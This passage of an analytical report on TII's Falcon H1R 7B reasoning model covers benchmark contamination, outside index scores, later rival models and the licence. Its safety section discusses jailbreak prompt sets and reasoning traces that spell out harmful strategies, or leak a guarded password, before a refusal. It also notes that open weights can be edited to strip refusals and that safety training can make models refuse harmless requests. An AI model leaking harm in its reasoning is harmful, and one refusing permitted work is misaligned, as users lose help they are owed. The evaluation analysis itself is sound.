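A model can also score well because it saw the test questions during training, a problem called contamination. Chaabane and colleagues searched their training data for the questions and found no matches for 12 of the 13 tests. For the other test, MMLU-Pro, they report contamination of 0.0005% in the fine-tuning data and 0.035% in the reinforcement-learning data.

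They searched only for exact text matches, which would miss reworded copies of test problems. For example, one test problem about two numbers with greatest common divisor 6 says "the product of two numbers is 360". If the training data had "two positive integers multiply to 360" instead, the search would find nothing, although a model that had learned that version could answer the test problem from memory. The search would also miss translations, renamed variables and even formulas typed differently. A check for shared phrases or similar meaning would catch more of these.

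The percentages also cover only the two reasoning stages. TII gives none for the 12 trillion tokens used to train the base model. Those tokens are more likely to include contest problems, because people discuss the problems and post solutions online after each contest. The teacher model that wrote the worked solutions may also have been trained on the problems.

The rivals face the same risk, and ServiceNow says it removed training examples that overlap with the tests but doesn't explain how it found them. Contamination would distort the comparison only if Falcon H1R had more of it than the others. Nothing in the results suggests that it did. Falcon H1R leads the best rival by 1.9 points on AIME 2024, the older of the two AIME contests, and by 10.3 points on AMO-Bench, the newest of the mathematics tests. If memorised contest problems explained its success, its lead should be largest on AIME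 2024 and smaller on new problems.

### The lead on AMO-Bench

AMO-Bench is TII's best evidence. According to *AMO-Bench* (2025), people wrote all the problems specially for the test, and the answers are short enough to grade without reading a proof. Models also score well below the maximum. In a later version of the paper, *AMO-Bench* (2026), the best of 36 models scored 63.1%, and most scored below 50%.

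Falcon H1R got about 290 of 800 attempts right, and GPT-OSS-20B, the runner-up, got 208. The standard error of that difference for repeated runs on the same problems is at most 2.3 points, so luck in sampling can't explain a gap of 10.3. The small number of problems is a bigger source of doubt. If the gap between the two models varied by about 35 points from one problem to the next, which is a guess but a plausible one, the standard error for a new set of 50 similar problems would be

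35 / √50 ≈ 5 points

The lead would then be about twice its standard error, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence. GPT-OSS-20B might also do better at a higher reasoning effort, if TII didn't already use the highest. On AIME 2025, OpenAI measured a gain of almost 20 points from medium to high effort.

Falcon H1R leads the other four larger models by wider margins, from 14 points over Apriel to 29 over Nemotron-H-47B. On the same rough assumption, each margin is at least close to three standard errors. TII's claim to beat models two to four times the size is therefore well founded for hard mathematics with a short final answer, even without the comparison to Nemotron-H-47B.

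## What outside tests found and how later small models compare

After the release, Artificial Analysis tested Falcon H1R 7B and gave it 16 on version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index, a result that TII added to its launch post. The best model at the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, scored 51. On the individual tests that both Artificial Analysis and TII ran, their results were nearly the same. The index score looks poor beside TII's claims mainly because most of the index covers work that TII did not train the model to do.

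### The same nine tests, run twice

Most readers see Artificial Analysis's scores on websites that copy its data. The fullest set is on LLMBase's *tii-uae Models*, which lists ten scores, nine of them for tests that TII also ran.

| Test | TII | Artificial Analysis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 83.1 | 80.0 | −3.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.6 | 72.4 | +3.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 61.3 | 66.1 | +4.8 |
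| MMLU-Pro | 72.1 | 72.5 | +0.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.1 | 10.8 | −0.3 |
| IFBench | 53.4 | 54.4 | +1.0 |
| SciCode (sub-problems) | 28.3 | 24.9 | −3.4 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | 25.4 | 27.8 | +2.4 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 4.9 | 2.3 | −2.6 |
| Long-context reasoning | none | 8.7 | |

Artificial Analysis's scores are higher than TII's on five of the nine tests and lower on four. Its average is 45.7 and TII's is 45.4. If TII had inflated its scores, most of the outside scores should be lower, so this is good evidence that TII measured Falcon H1R fairly.

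Artificial Analysis measured a lower score than TII reported on AIME 2025 but higher ones on LiveCodeBench and GPQA-Diamond. These results also make it less likely that TII inflated its scores on the three tests by using them to choose the final model.

The AIME difference could easily be chance. Artificial Analysis ran each AIME problem ten times, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so 80.0% is 240 correct answers out of 300. The gap between that score and TII's is 3.1 points, and the standard error of the difference is at most 2.9 points.

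The GPQA-Diamond difference is harder to explain by chance. One possible cause is a difference in the programs that read the answers. Artificial Analysis looks for a letter after the word "Answer" and, if it finds none, tries eight other patterns. A stricter program would mark some correct responses wrong. On LiveCodeBench, the two testers may have used different problems.

Artificial Analysis may have scored the model a little low on SciCode. In September 2026 it raised the time limit for each program from 60 seconds to 300 because it had been failing programs that were correct but slow.

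Falcon H1R did badly on Terminal-Bench Hard in both TII's run and Artificial Analysis's. It succeeded in seven of 141 attempts in the first and three of 132 in the second. Artificial Analysis used 44 tasks with three attempts each and let the model plan and act up to 100 times per attempt. On τ²-Bench Telecom, the model solved 95 of 342 cases. A case counts as solved only if the outcome is right, for example if the simulated customer's mobile data works at the end. Falcon H1R is still more than 30 points behind Apriel-1.5-15B-Thinker and GPT-OSS-20B on this benchmark when all three scores come from the same tester.

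The 8.7% on long-context reasoning is the one new result, and it is weak for a model that accepts 262,144 tokens. (Opper's page lists 11%, probably because Artificial Analysis changed the test's grader in August 2026 and the test itself in September.) TII's reasoning training used responses of at most 48,000 tokens, so the model got little training on very long texts. The hybrid design may also contribute, since the larger Falcon-H1-34B lost accuracy at recalling details from long texts.

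### How the index arrives at 16

Version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index came out in January 2026, the same month as Falcon H1R. It combines ten tests in four equally weighted categories: agents, coding, scientific reasoning and general ability. VentureBeat reported that Artificial Analysis removed AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro because the leading models had nearly mastered them. Falcon H1R's three highest scores are on those tests.

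*Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes the three replacements:

- In GDPval-AA, models produce documents, spreadsheets and diagrams of the kind people make at work. They can use a command line and the web, and another model compares their results in pairs.
- AA-Omniscience asks factual questions in technical fields and penalises wrong answers, so a model does better by declining to answer than by guessing.
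- CritPt has 71 unpublished physics problems at PhD level. GPT-5.2 led with under 12%, and several models solved none.

By a rough calculation, the change to version 4.0 would have lowered Falcon H1R's score by more than 60%, while the best models lost about a third. LLMBase lists ten scores for Falcon H1R, covering the seven tests that version 4.0 kept and the three it dropped, and their plain average is 42. Falcon H1R would therefore have gone from 42 to 16, while the best models went from 73 to about 50. The old index may not have weighted its tests equally, but reasonable weights would not close a gap that large.

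The coding category shows the effect on a smaller scale. LLMBase gives Falcon H1R a coding score of 9.8, which matches an average in which Terminal-Bench Hard counts twice as much as SciCode:

(2 × 2.3 + 24.9) / 3 ≈ 9.8

A model that solves 72% of LiveCodeBench's contest problems therefore gets less than 10 for coding.

TII replied that the new index puts more weight on agentic and tool-using work and "naturally favors a different capability profile". That is correct, but it doesn't excuse the result, because Artificial Analysis had added Terminal-Bench Hard and τ²-Bench Telecom to the index in September 2025, four months before the launch, and TII chose to report both. TII also trained the model on tool-calling examples. The score of 16 matters little to anyone who wants a model to solve contest problems, but it is a reason for caution for anyone who wants one to operate software.

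TII also points out that Artificial Analysis praised Falcon H1R's results on Humanity's Last Exam, τ²-Bench Telecom and IFBench compared with models of similar size. In that size group, the technology site AIgazine, relaying Artificial Analysis, put it ahead of NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 12B V2 but behind Qwen3 VL 8B, an Alibaba model of about the same size that can also read images.

The index has since moved further from what Falcon H1R does well. Version 4.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in June as "a shift toward agentic workloads", raised the weight of the agents category from 25% to 34%, dropped IFBench, and replaced Terminal-Bench Hard and τ²-Bench Telecom with harder tests. In May, CloudPrice still listed the model's score as 15.8. By September, Opper listed it as 7.8 under a later version of the index, with a rank of 351st out of 524 models. The model had not changed between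 the two listings, so an index score is hard to interpret without its version number.

### The 140 million tokens

Falcon H1R generated about 140 million tokens in Artificial Analysis's evaluation, according to AIgazine. That was fewer than the number generated by GLM-4.7, a Chinese model that led the open models with a score of 42. At the 1,500 tokens per second per GPU that TII measured, one GPU would take about 26 hours to generate 140 million tokens.

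TII acknowledges "higher output token usage", but says in the same post that the model generates fewer tokens than its competitors for a given accuracy. These statements are compatible because they concern different tasks and methods. TII found lower token use in competition mathematics, with DeepConf stopping most attempts early. Artificial Analysis let the model finish its answers and had no competition mathematics in its index. The only test in both sets is GPQA-Diamond, where Falcon H1R did not clearly use fewer tokens than models of its own size.

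TII's claim of token efficiency therefore shouldn't be extended to ordinary use, where the model gives one complete answer to each question and DeepConf saves no tokens.

TII attributes the high token use to agentic tasks, where it says the model tends to reason at greater length. This is possible, but the tasks would have to be very long. If GDPval-AA had 220 tasks, as a later version does, the three agentic tests came to about 700 attempts. To account for half of the 140 million tokens, each attempt would have to average about 100,000 tokens, such as 1,000 tokens of reasoning at each of 100 steps.

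The rest may come from long answers to ordinary questions. AA-Omniscience had 6,000 questions, and Humanity's Last Exam has over 2,000 that need no images. If the other 70 million tokens went to these two tests, the average would be about 8,600 per question, which is a lot for recalling a fact.

Repetition is another possible cause. On the model card, TII recommends allowing up to 65,536 new tokens and suggests settings that discourage endless repetition. An answer stuck in a loop runs until it reaches the limit, so 500 such answers would add about 33 million tokens. Only a token count for each test could show which explanation matters most.

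### Rivals measured by the same tester

The agreement between TII's and Artificial Analysis's results covers only Falcon H1R's own scores, but a claim that it beats other models depends just as much on those models' scores.

VentureBeat compared TII's own AIME 2025 score for Falcon H1R, 83.1%, with Artificial Analysis's scores for other models. This put Falcon H1R just above Apriel-1.6, ServiceNow's successor to the 15B model in TII's tables, which scored 82.7%. Artificial Analysis's own score for Falcon H1R is 80.0%, which puts Apriel-1.6 ahead by 2.7 points. Both gaps are too small to rank the models, which seem about level on this contest. The first gap equals about two of TII's 480 attempts, and the second is smaller than the standard error of a difference between two scores from 300 attempts each.

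The older Apriel-1.5-15B-Thinker gives a clearer example, because ServiceNow's paper lists several of the scores that Artificial Analysis measured for it.

| Test | Falcon's lead in TII's table | Falcon's lead with Artificial Analysis's scores for both |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | +3.1 | −7.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | +15.6 | −0.4 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | −43.0 | −40.6 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | −5.0 | −7.6 |

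TII's results put Falcon H1R ahead of Apriel on two tests, but it leads on neither in outside testing, mainly because TII measured much lower scores for Apriel than the outside testers did. TII's scores for Falcon H1R are therefore more reliable than the margins in its comparison tables.

Artificial Analysis has not tested every model on HMMT25 or AMO-Bench, where TII's margins are widest, so its results do not confirm or refute the strongest part of the size claim.

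### New contests and an independent application

An outside run of AIME 2025 can't rule out contamination, because the problems had been public for almost a year when TII released the model. AIME 2026, held in February 2026, would be a cleaner test. Falcon H1R seems to have no published score on it, and Artificial Analysis no longer reports AIME results.

A score on the new contest would need careful reading anyway. If the model's success rate varied by about 30 points from one problem to the next, which is a guess, the standard error for a fresh set of 30 problems would be

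30 / √30 ≈ 5.5 points

A score above about 72% on new problems would then be consistent with Falcon H1R's 83.1% on the 2025 contest. A score in the 50s would suggest that the 2025 problems had leaked into the training data or that the new ones were harder. Running Falcon H1R and its rivals on the same new problems would help separate these explanations.

*RAVEN* (2026) tested Falcon H1R 7B and three other Falcon models on a quite different task, analysing memory-corruption flaws, which are a common type of security hole in software. Its system first retrieved relevant documents and gave them to the model. The study compared ten ways of doing this, each on 105 samples, and graded the output on eight criteria.

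| Model in *RAVEN* | Lowest score | Highest score | Average over ten set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon H1 34B Instruct | 7.34 | 7.68 | 7.52 |
| Falcon H1R 7B | 6.73 | 7.32 | 7.07 |
| Falcon H1 7B Instruct | 6.50 | 6.90 | 6.74 |
| Falcon 3 10B Instruct | 5.72 | 6.11 | 5.89 |

The most useful comparison is with Falcon H1 7B Instruct, which TII built on the same 7B base but trained as a general assistant. Falcon H1R scored higher in all ten set-ups, so its reasoning training seems to help with a task outside contests and mathematics. The gain is modest, about two-fifths of the gap between Instruct and the 34B model, which scored highest in every set-up. Falcon H1R's scores varied the most, so anyone building such a system with it would need to choose the retrieval method more carefully. *RAVEN* includes no models from other developers, so it can't test TII's claim about larger rivals.

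### The best small open models in late 2026

By July 2026, other small open models were well ahead of Falcon H1R on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Comparación de modelos de IA pequeños con pesos abiertos (4B-40B)* lists version 4.1 scores of 21 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B and the 15B Apriel-1.6, and 22 for Google's Gemma 4 12B. If Falcon H1R's 7.8 is also from version 4.1, which seems likely given the dates, Qwen3.5 9B scored nearly three times as high with 9.7 billion parameters.

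Artificial Analysis now ranks models on a separate Progress Index. It uses item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates test difficulty and model ability together, so it can compare models evaluated on different tests. These are some of the leading models under 10 billion parameters in two November 2026 rankings from Artificial Analysis, *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* and *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)*.

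| Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Progress Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Horizon 7B | Institute of Foundation Models | 7 | 263 |
| K2 Horizon 3.7B | Institute of Foundation Models | 3.7 | 242 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | OpenBMB | 2.6 | 221 |
| LFM3-1.7B | Liquid AI | 1.7 | 216 |
| Granite 4.2 3B | IBM | 3 | 191 |

The first of these rankings shows only the top 12 models and ends at 246, so Qwen3.5 9B and others between 4 and 10 billion parameters could also belong in the table.

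K2 Horizon 7B is the clear leader. It also comes from Abu Dhabi, from the Institute of Foundation Models at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. By early December its score had fallen to 256 in Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*, probably because Artificial Analysis had recalculated the estimates, so gaps of a few points matter little. It was still the only model under 10 billion parameters in the top 12, three points above Gemma 4 31B, which is more than four times its size.

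Models with scores on both indexes allow a rough comparison between the two scales. K2 Horizon 7B's score of 256 falls between those of Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 35B A3B, which scored 29 and 32 on version 4.1 in July. That would put K2 Horizon 7B at about 30 on the older scale, almost four times the 7.8 of Falcon H1R, which has about the same number of parameters. This estimate assumes that both indexes measure similar abilities, but the gap is too large for an error in that assumption to reverse the ranking.

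Qwen3.5 9B also did well on a test unrelated to programming or agents. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) covers what a teacher needs to know to teach young children to read. Among models under 10 billion parameters, Qwen3.5 9B came first in English with 91.7%, and Gemma-4 E2B came second with 73.0%. In Kiswahili, their scores fell to 51.9% and 40.7%.

None of these scores measures competition mathematics, so Falcon H1R could still be among the best models of its size there. Strength in that area matters less than it did in January, because contest problems no longer distinguish the leading models and researchers have moved to harder tasks. In one newer test, models look for errors in mathematics papers. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the 375-billion-parameter K2 Horizon model found 35.7% of the known errors, compared with 77.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

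In its response to the score of 16, TII wrote that it expects future Falcon models to have "more targeted agentic training". None of the 12 models that Artificial Analysis listed in early December 2026 was from TII.

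## What the safety tests measured

The benchmarks in TII's comparison tables test how well Falcon H1R solves problems, but not how it handles requests for help with something harmful. Chaabane and colleagues tested this separately with 81,970 prompts. An automatic classifier rated 98.19% of the model's answers safe, but only 92.60% of its reasoning traces. TII attributes the gap to the model reasoning about harmful requests before refusing them. That is probably true of some traces, but TII doesn't report that anyone read them, and the classifier can't distinguish discussing harm from enabling it.

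### The prompts and the scores

TII took the prompts from five published collections and reports results for 18 test sets. Some prompts openly ask for something harmful, and others are jailbreaks, worded to get around a model's refusals. TII used Llama Guard 3 8B, a Meta model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, to rate the reasoning trace alone, the answer alone, and the two together. The figures below are the percentages of outputs rated safe for the test sets where traces scored lowest, the largest test sets, and WildJailbreak.

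| Test set | Prompts | Trace | Trace and answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench, jailbreak prompts | 50 | 80.00 | 90.00 | 90.00 |
| CatHarmfulQA | 550 | 82.16 | 97.82 | 98.00 |
| XSTest | 450 | 87.07 | 96.44 | 98.00 |
| AyaRedTeaming | 987 | 89.06 | 96.15 | 96.15 |
| ALERT, plain requests | 14,763 | 90.92 | 97.70 | 97.72 |
| ALERT, adversarial requests | 30,966 | 92.44 | 98.15 | 98.19 |
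| SALAD-Bench, base set | 21,318 | 93.29 | 98.60 | 98.58 |
| WildJailbreak | 2,210 | 96.10 | 98.51 | 98.31 |
| All 18 sets, weighted by size | 81,970 | 92.60 | 98.18 | 98.19 |

The classifier flagged about 6,070 traces and 1,480 answers as unsafe. At least three-quarters of the flagged traces, nearly 4,600, therefore led to an answer that passed.

The lowest score for answers was 90%, from a set of 50 jailbreak prompts on which five answers were flagged. With so few prompts, the true failure rate could be from about 3% to 22%. This result hardly affects the average, because ALERT and SALAD-Bench supply 88% of the prompts.

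The test sets also overlap, so TII's prompts cover far fewer than 81,970 distinct requests. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) took almost half of its 100 harmful requests from older collections, including AdvBench and HarmBench, which TII also used separately. According to *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), the 2,000 harmful prompts in WildJailbreak combine HarmBench requests with jailbreak tactics.

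All the prompts were fixed in advance, whereas a determined attacker would adapt them to the model. An attacker can also try again. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sampled five responses to each of 60 harmful requests. DeepSeek-R1 gave a safe response 93.7% of the time, but all five responses were safe for only 78.3% of the requests. TII doesn't mention repeated attempts in its safety tests.

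### TII's case for deliberation

TII argues that a model has to engage with a harmful request to determine why it should refuse. The model may consider how someone could misuse the information, what the user intends, and whether the request is an edge case. This puts sensitive material in the trace, so a classifier flags the trace more often than a short refusal. TII concludes that the lower scores for traces "do not indicate a safety failure."

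The results partly support this. On WildJailbreak, at least 57% of Falcon H1R's flagged traces led to an answer that passed, compared with 18% for the DeepSeek models that Jiang and colleagues tested on prompts from the same collection. Falcon H1R seems much more likely to give an answer that passes after a flagged trace.

The XSTest score also suggests that some flags were false alarms. *XSTest* (2023) has 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones. Many of the harmless ones sound dangerous, such as a question about killing (stopping) a Python process. The classifier flagged about 58 traces. If all of them came from the harmful prompts, it would have flagged 29% of those, well above the 20% on TII's worst test set, so it probably flagged some traces about harmless prompts too.

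But a trace can be harmful even when the model refuses in its final answer. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B was asked for help evading drug detection. It described detailed strategies in its trace, then refused in its answer. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on another open model, describes a test in which the model had to protect a password. The model sometimes wrote the real password in its trace while deliberating about whether the user had guessed it, which was a safety failure.

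To test its explanation, TII would need finer labels than safe and unsafe. *ReasoningShield* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) labels a trace safe, potentially harmful if it hints at a method without the details needed to carry it out, or harmful if it gives usable instructions. *HarmThoughts* (2026) labels each of 56,931 sentences in 1,018 traces by its role in moving the model towards or away from compliance. If most of Falcon H1R's flagged traces were only potentially harmful or moved away from compliance, TII's explanation would be much more convincing.

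### How reliable the classifier is

TII had a good reason to choose Llama Guard. Jiang and colleagues compared four automatic judges with human labels on 272 outputs from reasoning models. Llama Guard agreed with the humans 88.2% of the time, and the next best judge agreed 80.9% of the time.

Later tests of Llama Guard 3 were less favourable. Wu and colleagues tested 18 classifiers on 5,000 outputs and scored them out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of unsafe texts caught. Llama Guard 3 8B scored 63 on traces and 66 on answers, compared with 84 and 86 for the best classifier. It missed unsafe text at a considerably higher rate than it wrongly flagged safe text. Li and colleagues had three experts label outputs from commercial models, and Llama Guard 3 scored between 13 and 44 on the traces.

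This is awkward for TII, whose argument depends on false alarms. However, about half of the outputs in both tests were unsafe. If nearly all of Falcon H1R's traces are safe, even a low false-alarm rate would produce many wrong flags. Let u be the share of traces that are really unsafe, m the share of those that the classifier misses, and f the share of safe traces that it flags. Then

flagged share = u(1 − m) + (1 − u)f

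If the classifier misses half of the unsafe traces, each row below would produce the 7.4% that TII measured. That miss rate is close to the highest compatible with the classifier's F1 score in *TRACE*.

| Safe traces wrongly flagged (f) | Traces really unsafe (u) | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.8%, about 12,100 | 100% |
| 5% | 5.3%, about 4,400 | 36% |
| 7% | 0.9%, about 760 | 6% |

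The real number of unsafe traces could therefore be twice the number flagged or a small fraction of it. By labelling 300 randomly chosen flagged traces, human readers could estimate the share of correct flags to within about six percentage points. They would also need to read some unflagged traces to estimate how many the classifier missed. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked its automated scoring against 600 human labels and found 89.0% agreement, but the automated scoring missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks.

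TII's joint scores are also hard to reconcile with its scores for traces alone. The joint output includes the trace, so an unsafe trace should make the whole output unsafe. The joint score should then be at most 92.60%, but it is 98.18%. The classifier must have passed more than 4,500 outputs whose traces it had flagged when it judged them alone. The answer may have provided useful context, or the classifier may have judged mainly by the ending. Li and colleagues found that a safe conclusion often misleads such classifiers.

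WildJailbreak has a smaller anomaly in the same direction. The classifier flagged about 37 answers on their own but only about 33 outputs with the traces included. Extra text should not make an unsafe answer safe, so the drop is probably classifier noise. The 0.01-point difference between the overall joint and answer-only scores is therefore meaningless.

### Who can read the traces

TII suggests that organisations may want to show users only the answers and keep the traces for auditing or research. A company that runs the model as a service can do this. But anyone who downloads the parameters can also read the traces, so a refusal in the answer does not hide information that is already in the trace.

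For these users, the score for traces matters more than the score for answers. How much more depends on whether the flagged traces contain accurate instructions that are hard to find elsewhere, and TII did not measure that. TII's results also apply only to the model as released, and people with the parameters can edit it to suppress its refusals. Wu and colleagues used edited versions of two open models to generate unsafe outputs for their test.

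### Refusals of harmless requests

A model that refused every request would be useless, yet it would score close to 100% in TII's tests. A safety score therefore needs to be read alongside the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

TII already had the prompts to measure needless refusals. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, WildJailbreak has 210, and one of the JailbreakBench sets has 100. But Llama Guard checks only for unsafe content, so a needless refusal passes just as a helpful answer does. Including harmless prompts also makes some scores look better. The roughly nine flagged XSTest answers are 2% of all 450 prompts, but they would be 4.5% of the 200 harmful prompts if they were all responses to those.

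TII writes that on XSTest the model analyses potentially harmful scenarios "before ultimately declining assistance." Declining would be the wrong response to more than half of XSTest's prompts.

Safety training can make a model refuse far more harmless prompts. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested a 7B reasoning model that refused 1.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Two versions with extra safety training refused 36.4% and 41.2%. Falcon H1R's high safety scores don't show where it falls in this range.

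### The missing comparisons

TII did not run its safety tests on any rival models. The closest outside comparison comes from Jiang and colleagues, who found that 12 reasoning models gave safe responses to between 46% and 67% of 250 WildJailbreak prompts. Falcon H1R scored about 98% in TII's test. The prompts were not exactly the same, the versions of Llama Guard may differ, and the other models date from early 2025 or before. Still, a gap of 30 points is probably too large to come from differences in testing alone. Falcon H1R is likely safer than those models, perhaps because TII included safety examples in its fine-tuning data.

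TII also published no safety scores for the model as it was before reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct mathematics and nothing related to safety. Studies of other models disagree about how this kind of training affects safety.

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) used five sets of harmful prompts to compare models before and after training. Reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming lowered the share of harmful responses by about three percentage points, while fine-tuning on reasoning traces raised it by 25. Their theoretical explanation assumes a KL penalty, which TII removed. But they gave the penalty a weight of only 0.0001 when training their own 7B models, so removing it may make little practical difference.

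Kini, Reddy and colleagues found in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) that both kinds of training could make models' outputs more toxic. They gave models text that tends to draw out toxic continuations, along with neutral instructions. The average toxicity score was 17.7% for ordinary assistant models, 41.9% for models fine-tuned on reasoning traces, and 31.4% for models trained with GRPO and similar methods. They scored only the final outputs, not the reasoning traces.

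In both studies, fine-tuning did more harm than reinforcement learning. TII's reinforcement learning on mathematics therefore probably changed the safety of Falcon H1R's answers less than the earlier fine-tuning. This is less certain for the reasoning traces, because the reward depended only on the final answer. TII could measure the effect by running the same safety prompts on the fine-tuned version, which it already used as a baseline in its reasoning tests.

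The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) compares the safety of a cybersecurity reasoning model, similar in size to Falcon H1R, with that of its non-reasoning version and a general-purpose Llama model. It also gives results for the reasoning model with and without a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. With the system prompt, the model handled 93.00% of harmful prompts safely, and adding Llama Guard 3 8B as a filter raised this to 98.25%. TII doesn't say whether Falcon H1R had a system prompt in its safety tests, so developers who use the model without one can't be sure of getting the same scores.

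## What the licence allows and what TII kept back

The licence lets companies use, modify and sell Falcon H1R 7B without paying TII. But it also bans some uses, and TII can change the list of bans at any time, so the model isn't open source by the usual definition. TII published the parameters and a detailed technical report, but not the fine-tuning data, the name of the teacher model or the full training code.

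### Which licence applies

TII calls the licence the Falcon-LLM License on the model card and the Falcon TII License in a press release. TII's licence page has several texts, none of which mentions Falcon H1R. Three each cover a single older model (Falcon 180B, Falcon 2 11B or Falcon Mamba 7B). The fourth, the TII Falcon License of December 2024 (TII, 2024), covers any model that carries its copyright notice. It is very probably the licence for Falcon H1R, and the terms described here come from it.

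TII's earlier terms were stricter. Its May 2023 licence required royalties from commercial users (TII, 2023). A few months later, TII let companies build products on Falcon 180B for free but required separate permission to offer the model itself as an online service. The December 2024 licence has neither restriction. However, the 2023 Falcon-7B now has freer terms than Falcon H1R. TII's *Falcon models* page lists it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence.

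### Free use, credit and patents

The licence gives everyone a permanent, worldwide and irrevocable right to copy, modify and distribute the model free of charge. It does not exclude commercial use or set a limit on revenue or number of users. Anyone who distributes the model or a modified version must include the licence, mark the files they changed and bind recipients to TII's use policy.

Anyone who makes a public statement about a modified version must prominently include a line saying that it "is built using artificial intelligence technology from the Technology Innovation Institute". They can ask TII for different wording, which TII may not unreasonably refuse. The requirement covers only derivative works, so a company that runs the unmodified model doesn't have to include the line. NVIDIA's *tiiuae / falcon3-7b-instruct* page has it for an earlier Falcon model that NVIDIA optimised.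 VentureBeat quoted the version in TII's older licences, which has "Falcon LLM technology" in place of "artificial intelligence technology".

If a user sues anyone, not just TII, claiming that Falcon H1R infringes the user's patent, the user loses the patent rights granted under the licence on the day the suit is filed. The user keeps the copyright licence. VentureBeat reported that the whole licence ends automatically if a user sues TII over patents or breaks the use policy, but the licence text has no such rule. Apache 2.0, on which TII based its licence, has almost the same patent clause.

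TII provides the model without any warranty and gives no assurance that it doesn't infringe other people's rights. This matters more than usual because users can't check which datasets and teacher model TII used, or on what terms.

### Four prohibitions that TII can change

TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) is only four items long. Users may not use the model:

- in any way that breaks an applicable law or regulation;
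- to exploit or harm minors or other living beings, or to try to;
- to create or spread verifiably false information in order to harm others;
- to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others.

Few legitimate businesses would object to the aims, but some of the wording is loose. Read literally, the ban on harming "living beings" would cover software for pest control or fishing. "Disparage" could cover a harsh but accurate review, although the words "or otherwise harass" suggest that TII meant only abusive attacks.

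The bans also apply to what people make with the model's output. This could affect developers who train their own models on Falcon H1R's reasoning traces, as TII trained Falcon H1R on another model's. In the 2023 licence, TII counted any model trained on Falcon's output as a derivative work. The current definition doesn't mention such models, so their makers might not have to include the credit line to TII, but they still can't use Falcon's output to build something for a banned purpose.

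TII can change the policy after a user has adopted the model, as it could under the terms for Falcon 2. The licence defines the policy as the latest version on TII's website, which users are told to check for updates. It doesn't limit what TII may add, and it doesn't give users a notice period or the right to keep to the version in force when they downloaded the model. A company that built a product on Falcon H1R in January 2026 would therefore have to follow any ban TII added in 2027, even though its copyright licence is "irrevocable".

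So far TII has used this power sparingly, if at all. The policy TII posted for Falcon 2 in May 2024 has the same four prohibitions. It's unclear what would happen to a user who broke them. The copyright licence is subject to the other terms, so TII could argue that the user no longer had permission to use the model. The outcome might depend on the country, since the licence doesn't specify a governing law.

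### Why the model isn't open source

The standard test of whether a licence is open source is the Open Source Definition, ten criteria maintained by the non-profit Open Source Initiative. TII's licence clearly fails the criterion on fields of endeavour, which requires a licence to let people use the software for any purpose. The use policy rules out several purposes, and the licence requires everyone who redistributes the model to impose the same bans. Even the ban on illegal use is a restriction of this kind, because it makes breaking the law also a breach of the licence.

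TII can change the policy, which makes the conflict worse. Even if it deleted all four prohibitions, it could add new ones later, so nobody could certify that the licence would stay within the definition.

Another criterion requires source code, in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. By the definitions in TII's own licence, the release of Falcon H1R contained no source. The licence defines "source" form as the one preferred for making modifications, and includes training datasets in it. It classes a trained model as "object" form, like compiled software, and states that TII initially releases each model in object form only. These definitions undercut the argument that a model's parameters count as source because people usually adapt a model by training them further.

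The credit line and the patent clause are not serious obstacles. Open-source licences commonly require attribution, though TII's licence goes further than most by requiring a set sentence in every public statement.

Well before Falcon H1R, Hugging Face user JLouisBiz accused TII of misleading developers in *Falcon LLM is proprietary license, while deceptfully advertised as "Open Source"*, and asked it to drop the term "open source" or adopt a standard licence. The main complaint was about the 2023 royalty, by default 10% of a commercial user's revenue above $1 million, so a company that earned $1.5 million from a Falcon product would have owed TII $50,000. That objection no longer applies, but JLouisBiz's complaints about the credit line and the missing source also fit the current licence.

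The European Open Source AI Index, a Dutch-backed project that rates models on 14 aspects of openness, reached a similar conclusion about Falcon-H1-34B, a larger relative of Falcon H1R. Its *Falcon* page calls the Falcon LLM License "not an open license" and reports that the reviewers found no training code.

TII nevertheless calls Falcon H1R "an open-source model" in its press release, and its launch post has a section headed "Open Source Commitment". Many people in the industry use the term this loosely, for any model they can download and modify. TII was more careful in 2023, when it warned in its licence that the terms were "different to other 'open source' licenses". The accurate term for Falcon H1R is "open weights", meaning that the parameters are public. A company that approves software by checking for a standard open-source licence would need its lawyers to review TII's terms separately.

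### What TII published and what it withheld

| Material | Published? |
|---|---|
| Full parameters | Yes |
| Compressed versions (GGUF and FP8) | Yes |
| The base model, Falcon-H1-7B-Base | Yes |
| Main training settings and system prompt | Yes, in the technical report |
| General improvements to training software | Yes, in shared libraries |
| Fine-tuning examples and the names of their sources | No |
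| Name of the teacher model | No |
| Problems used in reinforcement learning | No |
| Custom reinforcement-learning code | No link in the technical report |

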